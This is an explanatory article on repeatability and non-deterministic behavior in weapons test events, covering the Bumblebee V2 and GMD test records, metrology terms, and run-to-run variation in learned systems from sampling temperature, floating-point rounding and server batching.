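# Repeatability and Non-Deterministic Behavior in Weapons Test Events

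## What a weapons test event is, and what repeatable means

Armed forces try a weapon out in scheduled test events before they buy it in quantity. A test event may take place on a firing range, at sea, in flight or in a laboratory, and it consists of one or more trials. A trial is one scored attempt by the system under test, such as a shot, an engagement or a mission. Testers run each trial under a stated condition, which covers the target, range, weather, light and any countermeasures, and record a success or a failure. Trials are expensive, so there are usually few of them, and the verdict depends on the assumption that a second attempt under the same condition would have gone much the same way. That assumption is weaker for learned systems, whose behavior comes wholly or partly from a model fitted to data. Such a system may hit on one shot and miss on another under the same condition,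 without anyone being able to identify what changed.

### One event, from plan to verdict

From July 6 to 10, 2026, soldiers of the US Army's 75th Ranger Regiment flew a small quadcopter called Bumblebee V2 at Fort Benning, Georgia (Scher, 2026, *Rangers assess Bumblebee V2 at Fort Benning for homeland defense*). The Bumblebee is an interceptor that stops a hostile drone by flying into it. Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the US defense department's counter-drone agency, ran the evaluation. The exercise took place in the last week of a three-week sprint that *JIATF 401 evaluating production decision for air-to-air interceptor* (Roaten, 2026) describes as the drone's first formal assessment.

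An event begins with a plan, which sets out what the testers want to learn. At Fort Benning they wanted to know how far the manufacturer, Perennial Autonomy, had improved the drone against the two smallest classes of target, according to Janes' *Special Report* (2026). The plan for a formal operational test must settle more, under department rules quoted in *Operational Testing*, a guide from the Defense Acquisition University (DAU). The service first holds a readiness review of earlier test results and remaining technical risks. For programs under special oversight, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation must approve the plan in writing. A contractor that helped develop the weapon may not help set the criteria for evaluating it. Once testing has begun, nobody may depart from the approved plan without the director's agreement, unless the need arises while that part of the test is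 under way.

In the trial itself, according to Janes, an intercept goes roughly like this. The operator launches the Bumblebee quadcopter and can hold it in position while trying to lock on to the target. Automatic target recognition software has to find the other drone in the camera picture and keep track of it. In the final phase the Bumblebee regulates its own speed, with slight corrections from the operator, and either hits the target or flies past. Janes' reporter watched it lock on to one low-flying target and then lose track of it. An operator explained that the software has more trouble picking out a drone in front of trees than against blue sky. In a handful of other cases the interceptor flew close, missed, and hit on a later attempt.

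After the flights, the testers gather their records. At Fort Benning these included the soldiers' comments and data that the maker of the target drones had collected from the drones. Under the rules that DAU quotes, a formal operational test is incomplete if the testers lose data that the plan requires, unless the director waives the requirement. Good records help testers explain failures as well as count them. Defense Daily reports in *Army Establishes Dedicated Counter-Drone Testing Lanes At Yuma* that the Army's lanes at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona have instruments precise enough to help a vendor find out why its system is failing.

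Scoring is often harder than it looks. The interceptor that missed and then hit counts as one success if a trial is one engagement, but as a failure and a success if a trial is one pass at the target, so the success rate depends on the definition. The plan therefore has to define a trial beforehand and set the pass threshold, which is the result the system must reach, such as eight hits in ten launches. Janes gives no pass threshold for Fort Benning.

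Testers can rule a trial a "no test", meaning it does not count because the conditions or the equipment were not as required. Representatives of the developer, the users, the testers and the evaluators debate disputed cases at a scoring conference, where they classify a test's incidents under criteria agreed beforehand. They might have to decide, for example, how to classify an incident at the Falcon Peak exercise, held at Yuma in September 2026. One drone there could not take off in the heat, according to *Часть противодроновых систем не сработала на испытаниях армии США в Аризоне* (2026), a summary of Bloomberg's reporting by the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. "No test" would be a fair ruling if the day was hotter than the requirement covers, but if the requirement includes desert summers, the drone failed.

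The last step is a recommendation to someone with the power to act on it. The Fort Benning team was to recommend to the task force's director, Brigadier General Matt Ross, whether the Bumblebee should stay at its current level of assessment or move to trials at several locations with different services. Operators and Army officials judged that the autonomous targeting had progressed but needed more development before production, according to Defense Daily's *Development Of Autonomous Targeting For Bumblebee Drone Progressing But Work To Do* (2026).

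These events fall into two broad categories, developmental and operational testing. Developmental testing helps engineers design the system and checks it against its technical specifications. In operational testing, military users try to accomplish a mission with the system under realistic conditions. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, describes the two as traditionally separate phases for aircraft. A system that fails its operational test goes back to developmental testing. The Fort Benning event had features of both. Soldiers flew the drone and officials called the event an operational assessment, but the engineers were still changing the product in response to the soldiers' feedback.

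### Repeatability and reproducibility

Metrology, the science of measurement, has exact terms for the assumption behind a single trial. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which publishes the field's international vocabulary, defines *measurement precision* as how closely values agree when someone measures the same or similar objects repeatedly under specified conditions. Repeatability is precision under a *repeatability condition of measurement*, in which the procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location stay the same and the measurements are repeated over a short time. Reproducibility is precision when the locations, operators and measuring systems differ, and JCGM advises reporting, as far as practical, what changed and what did not.

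A tester who calls a trial repeatable is making a claim about how much its results spread. The ISO standard *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* assumes that tests presumed to be identical generally do not give identical results. It treats repeatability as the smallest spread and reproducibility as the largest, with intermediate cases where some factors vary and others stay fixed.

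On the range, repeating an intercept means launching again soon afterwards with the same crew and software build, against the same type of target, in the same place and weather. The task force held one of these factors steady at Fort Benning by using experienced pilots. Sergeant Major Kellen Rowley, the task force's senior enlisted adviser, told Janes that this "takes out one variable", and that he would like novices to fly the next assessment. Using novices would move the test toward reproducibility, and the results could well vary more.

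At Falcon Peak, Vedomosti reports, a Bumblebee interceptor only clipped its target. Its makers adjusted the software, and on the next sortie the interceptor destroyed the target. Because the software had changed, the two flights were not repeats of each other. They can't show whether the change worked or whether the old software would also have destroyed the target on a second attempt. Test schedules leave little room to find out. *What’s unique about Northcom’s Falcon Peak 26.2 counter-drone exercise* (Vincent, 2026) cites a Yuma official who said that at least 20 vendors took part, with between 15 and 30 opportunities to intercept.

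Two things do not carry over cleanly from metrology. In a laboratory the item stays fixed and any spread belongs to the method of measuring it. In a weapons trial much of the spread belongs to the weapon, and the spread is part of what the testers need to know. The other difficulty is that ISO restricts its standard to results on a continuous scale. Miss distance in meters would qualify; a score of hit or miss does not. For scores of that kind a natural substitute is the chance that two trials agree. If every trial succeeds independently with probability *p*, both succeed with probability *p*² and both fail with probability (1 − *p*)², so

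agreement = *p*² + (1 − *p*)².

Two trials agree about 90% of the time at a success rate of 95%, and 68% of the time at 80%. At 50%, a repeat gives the tester no information about the previous trial's result. The formula also gives about 90% for a weapon that succeeds 5% of the time, so high repeatability does not mean that a weapon is effective.

### Three meanings of "non-deterministic"

A system is deterministic if it gives the same output whenever its input and internal state are exactly the same. It is stochastic if chance affects its output, so that its input and internal state determine only the probabilities of the possible outputs. Engineers, testers and officials often call a weapon "non-deterministic" when its results do not repeat, and they may mean any of three things.

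The simplest reason a repeated test can give a different result is that the software draws random numbers. Some route planners, for instance, generate candidate paths at random and choose among them, so two runs from the same starting point can take different routes. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Nondeterministic Behavior and Legibility in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, point out that a self-driving car may avoid a pedestrian because it detected the person, or because the planner happened to pick a path that did not cross the pedestrian's. A pass/fail score is the same in both cases.

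Another meaning applies to systems with no randomness, and understanding it takes some knowledge of how a learned system works. Programmers write ordinary software as a procedure. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) explains that developers instead train a learned system by having a model work through many examples and correcting it when its output is wrong. An image classifier in training receives pictures with labels such as "drone" or "bird", and after each batch of errors an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Computer vision models may have hundreds of millions of parameters. Developers usually freeze the parameters when training ends. In inference, which is the use of the finished model, the computer takes a new picture, does multiplications and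 additions with the parameters, and produces a score.

Suppose a classifier reports a drone whenever its score exceeds 0.50 (all figures here are invented). It receives a 640 by 480 color picture as 921,600 numbers and gives it a score of 0.58. The network is deterministic, so an engineer who saves that picture and runs it through the model a thousand times will get 0.58 every time, provided the computer does its arithmetic the same way on each run. Ten minutes later, the crew flies the intercept again with the same target at the same height. The sun has moved, the target tilts a little more into the wind, a branch hangs behind it, and the camera's electronic noise is different in every frame. The log entry lists the same condition for both flights, but the 921,600 numbers differ and the score is now 0.47, so the classifier reports no drone and the interceptor loses its lock.

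Nothing random happened inside the computer. The exact input never came back, and on a range it never will. Koopman, Kane and Black describe the same effect in pictures of pedestrians, where a system may detect a person in one image and miss the same person in another that a human could hardly tell apart from it. The Department of Defense guidebook calls the consequence "practical irreproducibility", because testers may be unable to recreate a test condition exactly at the level of the model's input. (In the metrologists' terms it is repeatability that suffers, since crew, place and equipment have all stayed the same.)

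A change in the input changes the outcome only if it moves the score past the point where the decision flips. The distance between the score and that point is the margin. A drone against a clear sky might score 0.95 on every flight, and small differences between the pictures would then not change the decision. That would fit what the operator at Fort Benning said about trees and sky, although Janes does not establish what caused the lost track. AFCEA's *Initial Counter-Drone Technologies Deliver a Sting* describes the Bumblebee's target recognition as based on artificial intelligence but does not explain how it works.

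People also say "non-deterministic" when they mean that nobody foresaw the behavior. The National Academies consider it certain that fielded models will meet conditions missing from their training data and behave in unanticipated ways, for example by mislabeling a kind of object that wasn't in the training data. Unforeseen behavior can still be repeatable. A classifier that mistakes a certain type of kite for a drone may do so every time the kite is flown, and testers can predict the error once they have seen it. Conversely, a planner that draws random numbers may not surprise an engineer who knows the probabilities involved.

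The mix-up causes arguments after a failed trial. The developer says the software is deterministic, the range officer says the result did not repeat, and both are right. Replaying the recorded input through the software often shows where the problem lies. If the output changes between replays, the computation varies. If every replay reproduces the miss but new flights sometimes hit, the sensor input varies. If all replays and flights fail the same way, the system is repeatable, and people's expectations of it were wrong.

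### Where the variation comes from

Run-to-run variation is the spread of results over trials that were meant to be identical, whatever the cause. In learned systems it has four main sources, all of which can affect an interceptor drone.

The computation can vary because of random draws or differences in rounding and timing inside the processor, so even an identical picture may not give an identical score. The input also varies from flight to flight, as it did for the classifier. Small differences then grow during a mission. A classifier working through saved pictures does not affect the next picture, but an interceptor that turns half a second late is in a different place when its camera takes the next frame, and from then on its software receives different scenes than it would have if the turn had been on time.

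Training is the remaining source of variation. Developers who train a model twice on the same data with different seeds (the numbers that initialize a random-number generator) get models with different parameters, which can give different outputs for the same picture. This matters when developers retrain the model between testing and fielding, because soldiers then receive a system that nobody has tested on the range. It does not affect repeats within one event as long as the build stays fixed.

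## What legacy tests assume when they rely on one trial

Older weapons also vary from one trial to the next, although people who explain the trouble with learned systems often say otherwise. Shells from one barrel land in different places, some fail to explode, and a missile can miss the kind of target that another missile of the same type hit a month earlier. Testers have always known this, but they still accepted weapons after a handful of shots because they relied on assumptions about why results vary and by how much. Most of those assumptions are well founded for shells and rockets.

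### How much conventional weapons vary

For bombs, shells and ballistic missiles the usual measure of spread is the circular error probable (CEP), the radius of a circle around the aim point that catches half the rounds. If the aim is unbiased and the errors follow a bell curve of the same width in every direction, the chance that a round lands within a distance *R* is

1 − 0.5ᵏ, where k = (*R* / CEP)².

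The US Air Force quotes a CEP of 5 meters or less for the JDAM, a kit that adds satellite guidance to an ordinary bomb. With a CEP of exactly 5 meters, 94% of bombs land within 10 meters of the target, and about one in six misses by more than 8 meters. An 8-meter miss in a single drop is therefore little reason to think the bomb is faulty.

Fuzes vary too. The dud rate is the share of munitions that fail to go off. When the United States sent Ukraine artillery shells filled with bomblets in 2023, the Defense Department put their dud rate at no more than 2.35%, or roughly 23 unexploded bomblets per thousand.

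Probability of kill is the chance that one shot destroys its target. The Missile Defense Agency's *Ballistic Missile Defense Intercept Flight Test Record* (2021) gives public figures for a similar measure in missile defense. By August 2021 the Navy's Aegis system had made 44 intercepts in 55 attempts, or 80%. THAAD, a land-based system that defends a region, had made 16 in 16. The Patriot PAC-3 had made 31 in 36, a figure found by subtracting one of the agency's totals from another. These tallies mix different targets and missile versions, so they estimate the probability of kill only roughly.

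Commanders deal with such odds by firing more than once. Two independent shots that each hit with probability 0.8 give at least one hit 96% of the time. This calculation requires a stable hit probability and independent misses, but not identical results.

### Twenty tests in twenty-four years

The US Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) system, which is meant to stop a small number of long-range missiles aimed at the United States, is an extreme case of judging a weapon on few trials. According to *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System*, a profile by the Washington research institute CSIS, an interceptor launches from a silo in Alaska or California and releases a kill vehicle, which tracks the warhead with its own sensors and destroys it by hitting it.

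In August 2021, the Missile Defense Agency credited the Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) system with 12 successful intercepts in 19 attempts since 1999, but it also listed eight failures. The totals don't match because the agency counted a March 2019 test, in which the crew fired two interceptors, as two intercepts but one attempt. Its 2018 record had listed 10 intercepts in 18 attempts. The 2018 record also credited THAAD with 15 intercepts in 13 attempts, because two tests had two targets each. By 2021 the agency was counting each of those targets as an attempt. Counting each GMD test once gives 11 successes in 19 attempts.

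Another hit followed in December 2023, in a test that Janes reports was the first in which a three-stage interceptor flew without igniting its third stage. The test ended what Inside Defense describes as a "strategic pause" of nearly five years and brought the tally to 12 hits in 20 tests, or 60%.

The GMD list has one "no test", from May 2007, when the target malfunctioned after launch and the crew never fired the interceptor. The agency left the event out of the count, then ran the test again four months later and scored a hit. In December 2004 and February 2005, the interceptor itself stayed on the ground, once because of a faulty software configuration and once because a support arm in the silo did not retract. The agency counted both tests as failures, even though an intercept was not an objective of the 2004 test. It also counted a hit in September 2006 in a test meant only to collect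 data. In practice, the agency excludes a trial when the target fails but records a failure when the weapon does. It also counts failures caused by the crew, attributing two of the eleven Aegis failures to operator error.

Excluding the 2007 event is reasonable because a broken target gives no information about the interceptor. But with so few trials, every such decision changes the success rate. On the day of the May 2017 intercept, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Expert* (2017), a press statement, put GMD's success rate since 2004 at 40%. The agency's list shows five hits in ten scored tests for that period. The rate becomes 40% if one leaves out the data-collection hit of 2006 and counts the 2007 target failure against the system.

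The tally also pools different interceptors. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Shielded from Oversight* (2016), the ten tests from 1999 to early 2005 used prototype and surrogate parts. Testers set up all ten interceptors at Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific, where the radars that would guide a real shot were over the horizon. Five of the tests failed, and in two of those the interceptor never left the ground. Since September 2006, GMD has hit in seven of ten scored tests. Grego (2014), in *Comments on the Ground-Based Midcourse Missile Defense Test Record*, objected to the official figure of the time, 9 of 17, because it combined prototypes with two later versions of the kill vehicle. The interceptors in the silos also differ, and no single version has the 60% success rate. CSIS puts the 2019 fleet at 20 interceptors with the oldest fielded kill vehicle, 16 with its successor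 and 8 with a revision of that successor.

*Missile Defense System (MDS)*, the fiscal 2025 assessment by the defense department's operational test office (DOT&E), still credits GMD with a demonstrated ability to defend the country against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures, provided all the supporting sensors are working. It lists no live GMD intercept that year. In June 2025 a new radar in Alaska tracked a real target missile, and GMD simulated firing at it.

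Twelve hits in twenty tests could not support that verdict alone, because it depends on what else testers believe about the weapon.

### What the few shots rest on

Relying on one trial assumes that testers know the physics. According to the National Academies, the Air Force's test process has always involved comparing expected with actual performance. Before a missile is launched, engineers can calculate its acceleration, height and speed for every second of flight from its mass, thrust and drag. During the flight, the missile radios back measurements, which the engineers compare with the prediction. A hit alone could be luck, but a flight that follows the predicted curve for several minutes provides hundreds of agreements between theory and measurement, which a wrong theory would be unlikely to produce. Much of a single trial's value as evidence comes from this agreement, because it confirms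 a model that already covers many other shots.

Legacy tests also assume that performance changes smoothly from one condition to the next. If a rocket flies as predicted to 20 kilometers and to 40, testers don't expect it to tumble at 30. The Department of Defense guidebook on testing artificial intelligence describes the performance envelope of a physical system as a set of simple limits, such as an aircraft's range of altitude and speed or an artillery piece's minimum and maximum range, within which behavior changes slowly. Testers know where to find the exceptions. The behavior of an aircraft or shell changes abruptly near the speed of sound, for example, so a sensible plan puts extra trials there. Smoothness lets testers run a few trials at well-chosen points and interpolate, or estimate the values between them.

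A test shot usually destroys the round, so any conclusion concerns the rounds that remain. Testers can draw conclusions about those rounds because a factory builds a production lot from the same drawings, materials and machines, and checks the parts as it goes. For a missile that has been in service a long time, they can also combine results over the years. In March 2026 the Air Force launched an unarmed Minuteman III, a nuclear missile it has kept in silos for decades. *Air Force Conducts Minuteman III ICBM Test Launch* (Jamison, 2026) places the flight in a program of hundreds of similar launches that tracks the reliability of the whole fleet. With that record, testers don't have to judge the Minuteman on one launch. GMD has no such history, and its fleet contains several versions, so the assumption that units are alike is weaker there than for most weapons.

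Testers use simulation to cover conditions that are too expensive to test in flight. The Missile Defense Agency states that its flight tests provide data to "anchor models and simulations", which it then uses to verify performance. Testers fly a few test points, adjust the simulation until it reproduces them, and run it for raids, decoys and trajectories that they will never stage. A simulation validated against ten flights may still be wrong about a different kind of flight. DOT&E criticizes the missile-defense simulations in the fiscal 2025 assessment because independent reviewers have yet to accredit parts of them, including the models of intercept debris. It adds that adversaries are developing threats faster than the agency can model them. This has long been a weakness for GMD, which has been simulated far more than it has been flown.

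Finally, testers who rely on one trial assume that engineers can find and fix the cause of a failure. The eight GMD failures include a cooling fault that disabled the kill vehicle's infrared sensor, the software configuration and silo arm problems already mentioned, and three cases in which the kill vehicle did not separate from its booster. Five of the eight tests ended before the kill vehicle could begin homing. Engineers learned a great deal about particular parts from those five, but almost nothing about the hardest step of the intercept.

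The December 2010 miss shows how the repair process is meant to work. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *No Early Christmas Present* reported that the target flew, the interceptor launched, the kill vehicle deployed and the sensors performed as planned, but there was no intercept. The agency traced the miss to a guidance error in the last seconds of flight. In January 2013 it flew a kill vehicle without a target to check the remedy, according to SLDinfo's *U.S. Missile Defense Takes Big Step Forward With Successful Tests* (2014), and in June 2014 it repeated the intercept test and hit the target. If the agency identified the right cause and the remedy works, the 2010 failure should no longer count in a forecast of the next shot, and a program with a poor record can still argue that its current version is good.

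Repairing a fault is only a limited reason to discount the failure it caused. The cause is sometimes only probable, as with an Aegis miss in January 2018, for which the agency names a faulty arming device as the "most likely" cause. Other faults can also remain after one is fixed. Between the 2013 check flight and the 2014 hit, another GMD interceptor failed because its kill vehicle did not separate, thirteen years after the first failure of that kind. Each repair also changes the weapon slightly, so earlier hits become less representative of it too. A program that discounts old failures because of repairs should therefore discount some of its old successes.

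### The statisticians' objection and the price of a shot

Congress created DOT&E in 1983 to oversee operational testing independently. By the 1990s the Defense Department was asking statisticians whether the tests could support the verdicts based on them. In response, the National Research Council's *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998) reviewed how the services planned operational tests and analyzed the results, and concluded that better statistical practice would bring substantial gains.

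The panel argued in its National Academies volume that when a trial destroys the weapon, or when each unit is very expensive, it is often infeasible to run a test large enough for a clear pass or fail with "any reasonable level of statistical confidence". Even THAAD's 16 successes in 16 attempts are compatible with a true success rate somewhat below 100%. The panel also criticized policies that made testing less efficient by keeping evaluators from using all the relevant information, and it proposed a new role for operational testing in system development.

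In 2010 DOT&E's director, Michael Gilmore, told the services to plan operational tests as designed experiments, in which testers choose in advance which conditions to combine and how many trials they need to detect a difference that matters. The Department of Defense's *Test and Evaluation Master Plans and Test and Evaluation Strategies* (2024) contains the current rules, which apply explicitly to missile defense. They require plans to use science-based test design, including methods of statistical inference, and to combine live results with simulation.

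Better statistics did not always change decisions. *Summary of the National Research Council Report on "Reliability Growth"* (Cherry, Easterling and colleagues, 2015) reports that half of the 52 major systems on which DOT&E reported to Congress between 2006 and 2011 missed their reliability thresholds, but all 52 went into full-rate production. Officials had the evidence and still bought the systems that fell short, often because they thought the forces needed them urgently.

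The usual reply to the statisticians is that live shots cost too much to repeat, which is hard to dispute for long-range missile defense. CSIS reports a $17 billion contract to develop 20 next-generation interceptors, or $850 million each including development. Ten extra shots to estimate the success rate more precisely would use half of them. Still, DOT&E refused to approve the Missile Defense Agency's test plan in December 2024 because it set aside too few flight-test resources, so the government's own testers do not accept that every omitted shot was unaffordable.

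Cost explains why a program flies few trials, but it is no reason to trust their results. That trust has to come from the physics, a smooth response, a uniform lot, the simulation and the repair of faults. Where those hold, a handful of shots can be enough. For an interceptor drone, the price of a round is a much smaller obstacle, and range time, targets and crews are more likely to limit the number of trials.

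### Which assumptions a learned system weakens

The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) points out that every sensing system receives uncertain data because of sensor noise, dropouts and changing surroundings. Even a heat-seeking missile never gets the same picture twice. Many learned models differ from conventional systems because nobody has a good theory of how their output responds to such disturbances, and their failures can be brittle and counterintuitive.

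Testers can't reliably interpolate between tested points when a system's performance doesn't vary smoothly. With many common machine-learning methods, according to the Department of Defense guidebook, regions of unacceptable performance may be scattered throughout the range of conditions instead of lying at its edges. In most cases, no theory predicts where performance will change abruptly, the way an aircraft's behavior does near the speed of sound. The usual methods of statistical test design assume a continuous response between tested points, so they tend to make a learned system look more predictable than it is. DOT&E promoted statistical test design as a remedy for bare pass/fail testing, but that remedy depends partly on the smoothness that learned systems lack. According to a related Department of Defense web page, when a system can be in a great many states, comprehensive testing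 is feasible only if testers can describe its performance envelope. Researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the department, go further about autonomous systems, arguing that testers could never cover even a representative sample of the possible combinations of inputs, memory contents and missions.

The assumption that units are alike holds up better. Two copies of a frozen model have exactly the same parameters, whereas no two rocket motors are exactly the same. Retraining changes those parameters, and the National Academies hold that a retrained model needs regression testing, meaning a fresh check that what worked before still works. Replacing a faulty silo arm leaves the seeker alone, but retraining a classifier to recognize drones against trees may change its scores against clear sky.

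A similar distinction applies to simulation. A flight model of a drone's motors and airframe can be as good as any other flight model. But a simulator that feeds a learned classifier must also generate images, and a small difference from real camera images may change the classifier's output even if the people validating the simulator cannot see it.

| Assumption | Why it lets a few trials count | Effect of a learned system |
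|---|---|---|
| The physics is known | Each trial checks a detailed prediction | Weakened for the learned part; intact for airframe, motor and warhead |
| Performance changes smoothly between conditions | Results at a few points cover the points between | Weakened most |
| Units of a lot are alike | One round can stand for the others | Intact while the build is frozen; weakened by retraining |
| A validated simulation fills the gaps | Computer runs replace shots that nobody can afford | Weakened where the simulator must supply the sensor picture |
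| A failure has a cause that engineers can find and fix | An old failure drops out of the forecast | Weakened: there may be no broken part, and retraining can alter other behavior |

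## Variation inside the computer: sampling, rounding, batching and timing

Replaying the same recorded input through a frozen model can give different answers. The cause may be a random number the software draws on purpose, a rounding difference, other work on the same computer, or the timing of messages inside a vehicle. Few of these affect a small image classifier, but nearly all can affect a language model on a shared server.

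### Drawing the next word

A language model writes text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step it computes a score for each token in its vocabulary, which typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. A program called the decoder picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model then scores the vocabulary again using the longer text. Many decoders use sampling, which means they pick at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to be picked.

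The decoder gets from scores to probabilities with the softmax function. If the vocabulary has *K* tokens with scores *z*₁ to *z*ₖ, the probability of token *i* is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / [exp(*z*₁ / *T*) + … + exp(*z*ₖ / *T*)].

*T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) applies the formula to a customer-service program with four possible actions. Looking up the order scores 2.5, escalating the case 1.35, asking a question 1.0 and refusing the request −1.0. At a temperature of 1, the four exponentials are 12.18, 3.86, 2.72 and 0.37, which add up to about 19.1, so the program looks up the order with probability 12.18 / 19.1, or 64%. Raising the temperature evens out the probabilities, and lowering it concentrates them on the action with the top score.

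| Temperature | Look up | Escalate | Ask | Refuse | Chance that two runs agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% | 76% |
| 1 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% | 47% |
| 2 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% | 32% |

The last column is the sum of the squared probabilities, calculated the same way as the chance that two trials both hit or both miss. At a temperature of 1, a mission planner choosing among four maneuvers with these scores would repeat its choice less than half the time, even with every other condition held constant.

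To choose a token, the decoder lays the probabilities end to end between 0 and 1, generates a random number in that interval, and picks the token whose segment contains that number. At a temperature of 1, a draw of 0.50 leads to looking up the order and a draw of 0.70 leads to escalating. The random numbers come from a deterministic algorithm, so the same seed produces the same draws.

As the temperature approaches zero, the top-scoring token takes almost all the probability. At exactly zero, the formula would divide by zero, so most software simply takes the top token every time. This is called greedy decoding, and it uses no random numbers. Operators can't always choose greedy decoding. According to *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, some reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer, do not accept a temperature of zero.

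Greedy decoding (temperature zero) is not always the most accurate choice. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), 40% of the tested combinations reached their best overall accuracy at a temperature above zero. However, the typical gap between the best and worst temperature was about two percentage points, so a program that wants repeatable answers would seldom lose much accuracy by switching sampling off.

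### Why the order of addition matters

Greedy decoding ought to give the same text every time, and in exact arithmetic it would. Computers, however, store most numbers in floating-point formats, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round after every operation. Numbers such as 0.1 have no exact binary form, so they carry a tiny error from the start. In the common 64-bit format,

(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001,

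0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6.

The order in which a computer adds 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 can change the result. In double-precision arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 is slightly above 0.3, and the total is still slightly too high after 0.3 is added. If the computer adds 0.2 + 0.3 first, the result rounds to exactly 0.5, and adding 0.1 gives the closest number to 0.6 that the format can hold. The two totals differ by about one part in five thousand trillion. This difference is harmless in nearly every use, but a classifier that reports a drone whenever its score exceeds 0.6 would report one for the first total and not for the second.

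A near-tie of that kind is rare in 64-bit arithmetic, but large models usually run in much coarser formats, which take less memory and compute faster. One popular format, bfloat16, uses 16 bits, and its numbers between 1 and 2 are 0.0078 apart. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, which is more than half that gap, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds them to 1 one at a time, the result rounds back down to 1 each time. In the 32-bit format, both orders give the same answer. Every score a language model produces depends on an enormous number of such additions across its layers.

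They also show such a difference changing a close decision. Two runs of the same model wrote identical text up to a point where the leading candidates for the next word were "know" and "have". In one run "know" led by 49.75% to 43.91%, but in the other "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, so greedy decoding chose different words. The first run's lead corresponds to a gap of 0.125 between the two words' scores. That is a single step of bfloat16 for scores between 16 and 32, so the lead may have been no more than one rounding step wide.

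### Batching on a server

Rounding explains how two sums can differ, but not why the order of addition would change from one run to the next. Most models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which do thousands of calculations at once. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* showed that the common explanation, that GPUs add up results in whatever order the calculations finish, is mostly wrong for language models. Its test program multiplied the same two large matrices a thousand times on a GPU and got identical bits every time. Some GPU operations do depend on which processor core finishes first, but a language model normally uses none of them when it answers a request.

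The order of the additions changes because of batching. A server with many users groups their requests into batches because a GPU works far more efficiently that way. The routines that multiply the matrices, called kernels, divide the work according to the size of the batch. For a lone request, a kernel may split one long sum among several cores and then combine the partial sums. For a large batch, it may give each whole sum to one core. Both methods are correct, but they round differently. The server will produce exactly the same outputs for exactly the same set of requests, but a single user can't see or control what other people are asking at that moment, so the same question can get different answers.

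Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero, with answers of 1,000 tokens each. It got 80 distinct answers, and the most common one came up 78 times, so two answers picked at random would match less than 8% of the time. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers went on to say that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York", and eight said "New York City". Both are true, which shows a limit of the experiment, since it counted differences in wording and not errors.

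In *MarginGate*, Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026) measured how often a model chooses a different token at a single step when it runs in batches. They ran five openly available models on mathematics and programming problems and compared the batched output with a fixed reference, counting only the steps before the two texts had diverged. The chosen token changed in 0.3% to 1.3% of those steps. On four of the five models, the alternative token was always among the top three candidates.

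A rate of 1% per step adds up quickly over an answer with hundreds of steps. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and again under ordinary server load. The two answers typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference they had almost nothing in common word for word. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) found that 53.8% of a small model's answers to 256 mathematics questions differed somewhere when the questions were run in a batch of 32 instead of alone.

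Whether the differences change a test score depends on the task and the number of questions. Yuan and colleagues ran four models under 12 set-ups that combined two types of GPU, two numbers of GPUs and three batch sizes. In bfloat16, one reasoning model's accuracy on AIME'24, a short set of competition mathematics problems, had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the set-ups. Its accuracy on the much longer MATH500 varied by about 1 point. Much of the variation on AIME'24 therefore reflects the small number of questions, which is a concern for weapons tests because they often have even fewer trials. Because the equipment changed as well as the batch size, these figures describe reproducibility, not repeatability.

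Some of the apparent variation can come from the scoring. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026) reports that batching changed 0.51% of the labels for whether a model had responded safely, compared with 0.14% of the labels for ordinary capability. Reviewers read 63 of the candidate changes and judged only 17 to be real changes in behavior. Most of the others were errors by the automated scorer, for example when a model had worded a refusal differently.

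A tester who tries only one text length can also miss the effect of batching and conclude that the model is repeatable. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty ran texts of different lengths through one model, alone and in batches, and compared the scores. At 384 tokens, batches of 8 and 16 changed the gap between the top two scores in more than half of all steps. At 512 tokens, no batch size they tried changed anything, because the kernels happened to add in the same order. When they reran every text alone as a control, no token changed, so they describe the disturbance as a small set of possible arithmetic paths, not as random noise.

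Batching affects sampled text as well as greedy text. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) tracked token probabilities on four models and four types of processor. The shifts were significant for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 and much smaller near 0 and 1. These shifts move the boundaries between tokens on the interval from 0 to 1, so a fixed seed can produce the same random number but select a different token.

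### Timing on a vehicle

Several programs share a drone's computer, although outside users do not. One program reads the camera, and others detect objects, combine sensor data, plan a path and steer. They pass messages to one another while the operating system controls which program runs next. Small delays can change the order in which messages arrive or determine whether a message arrives in time.

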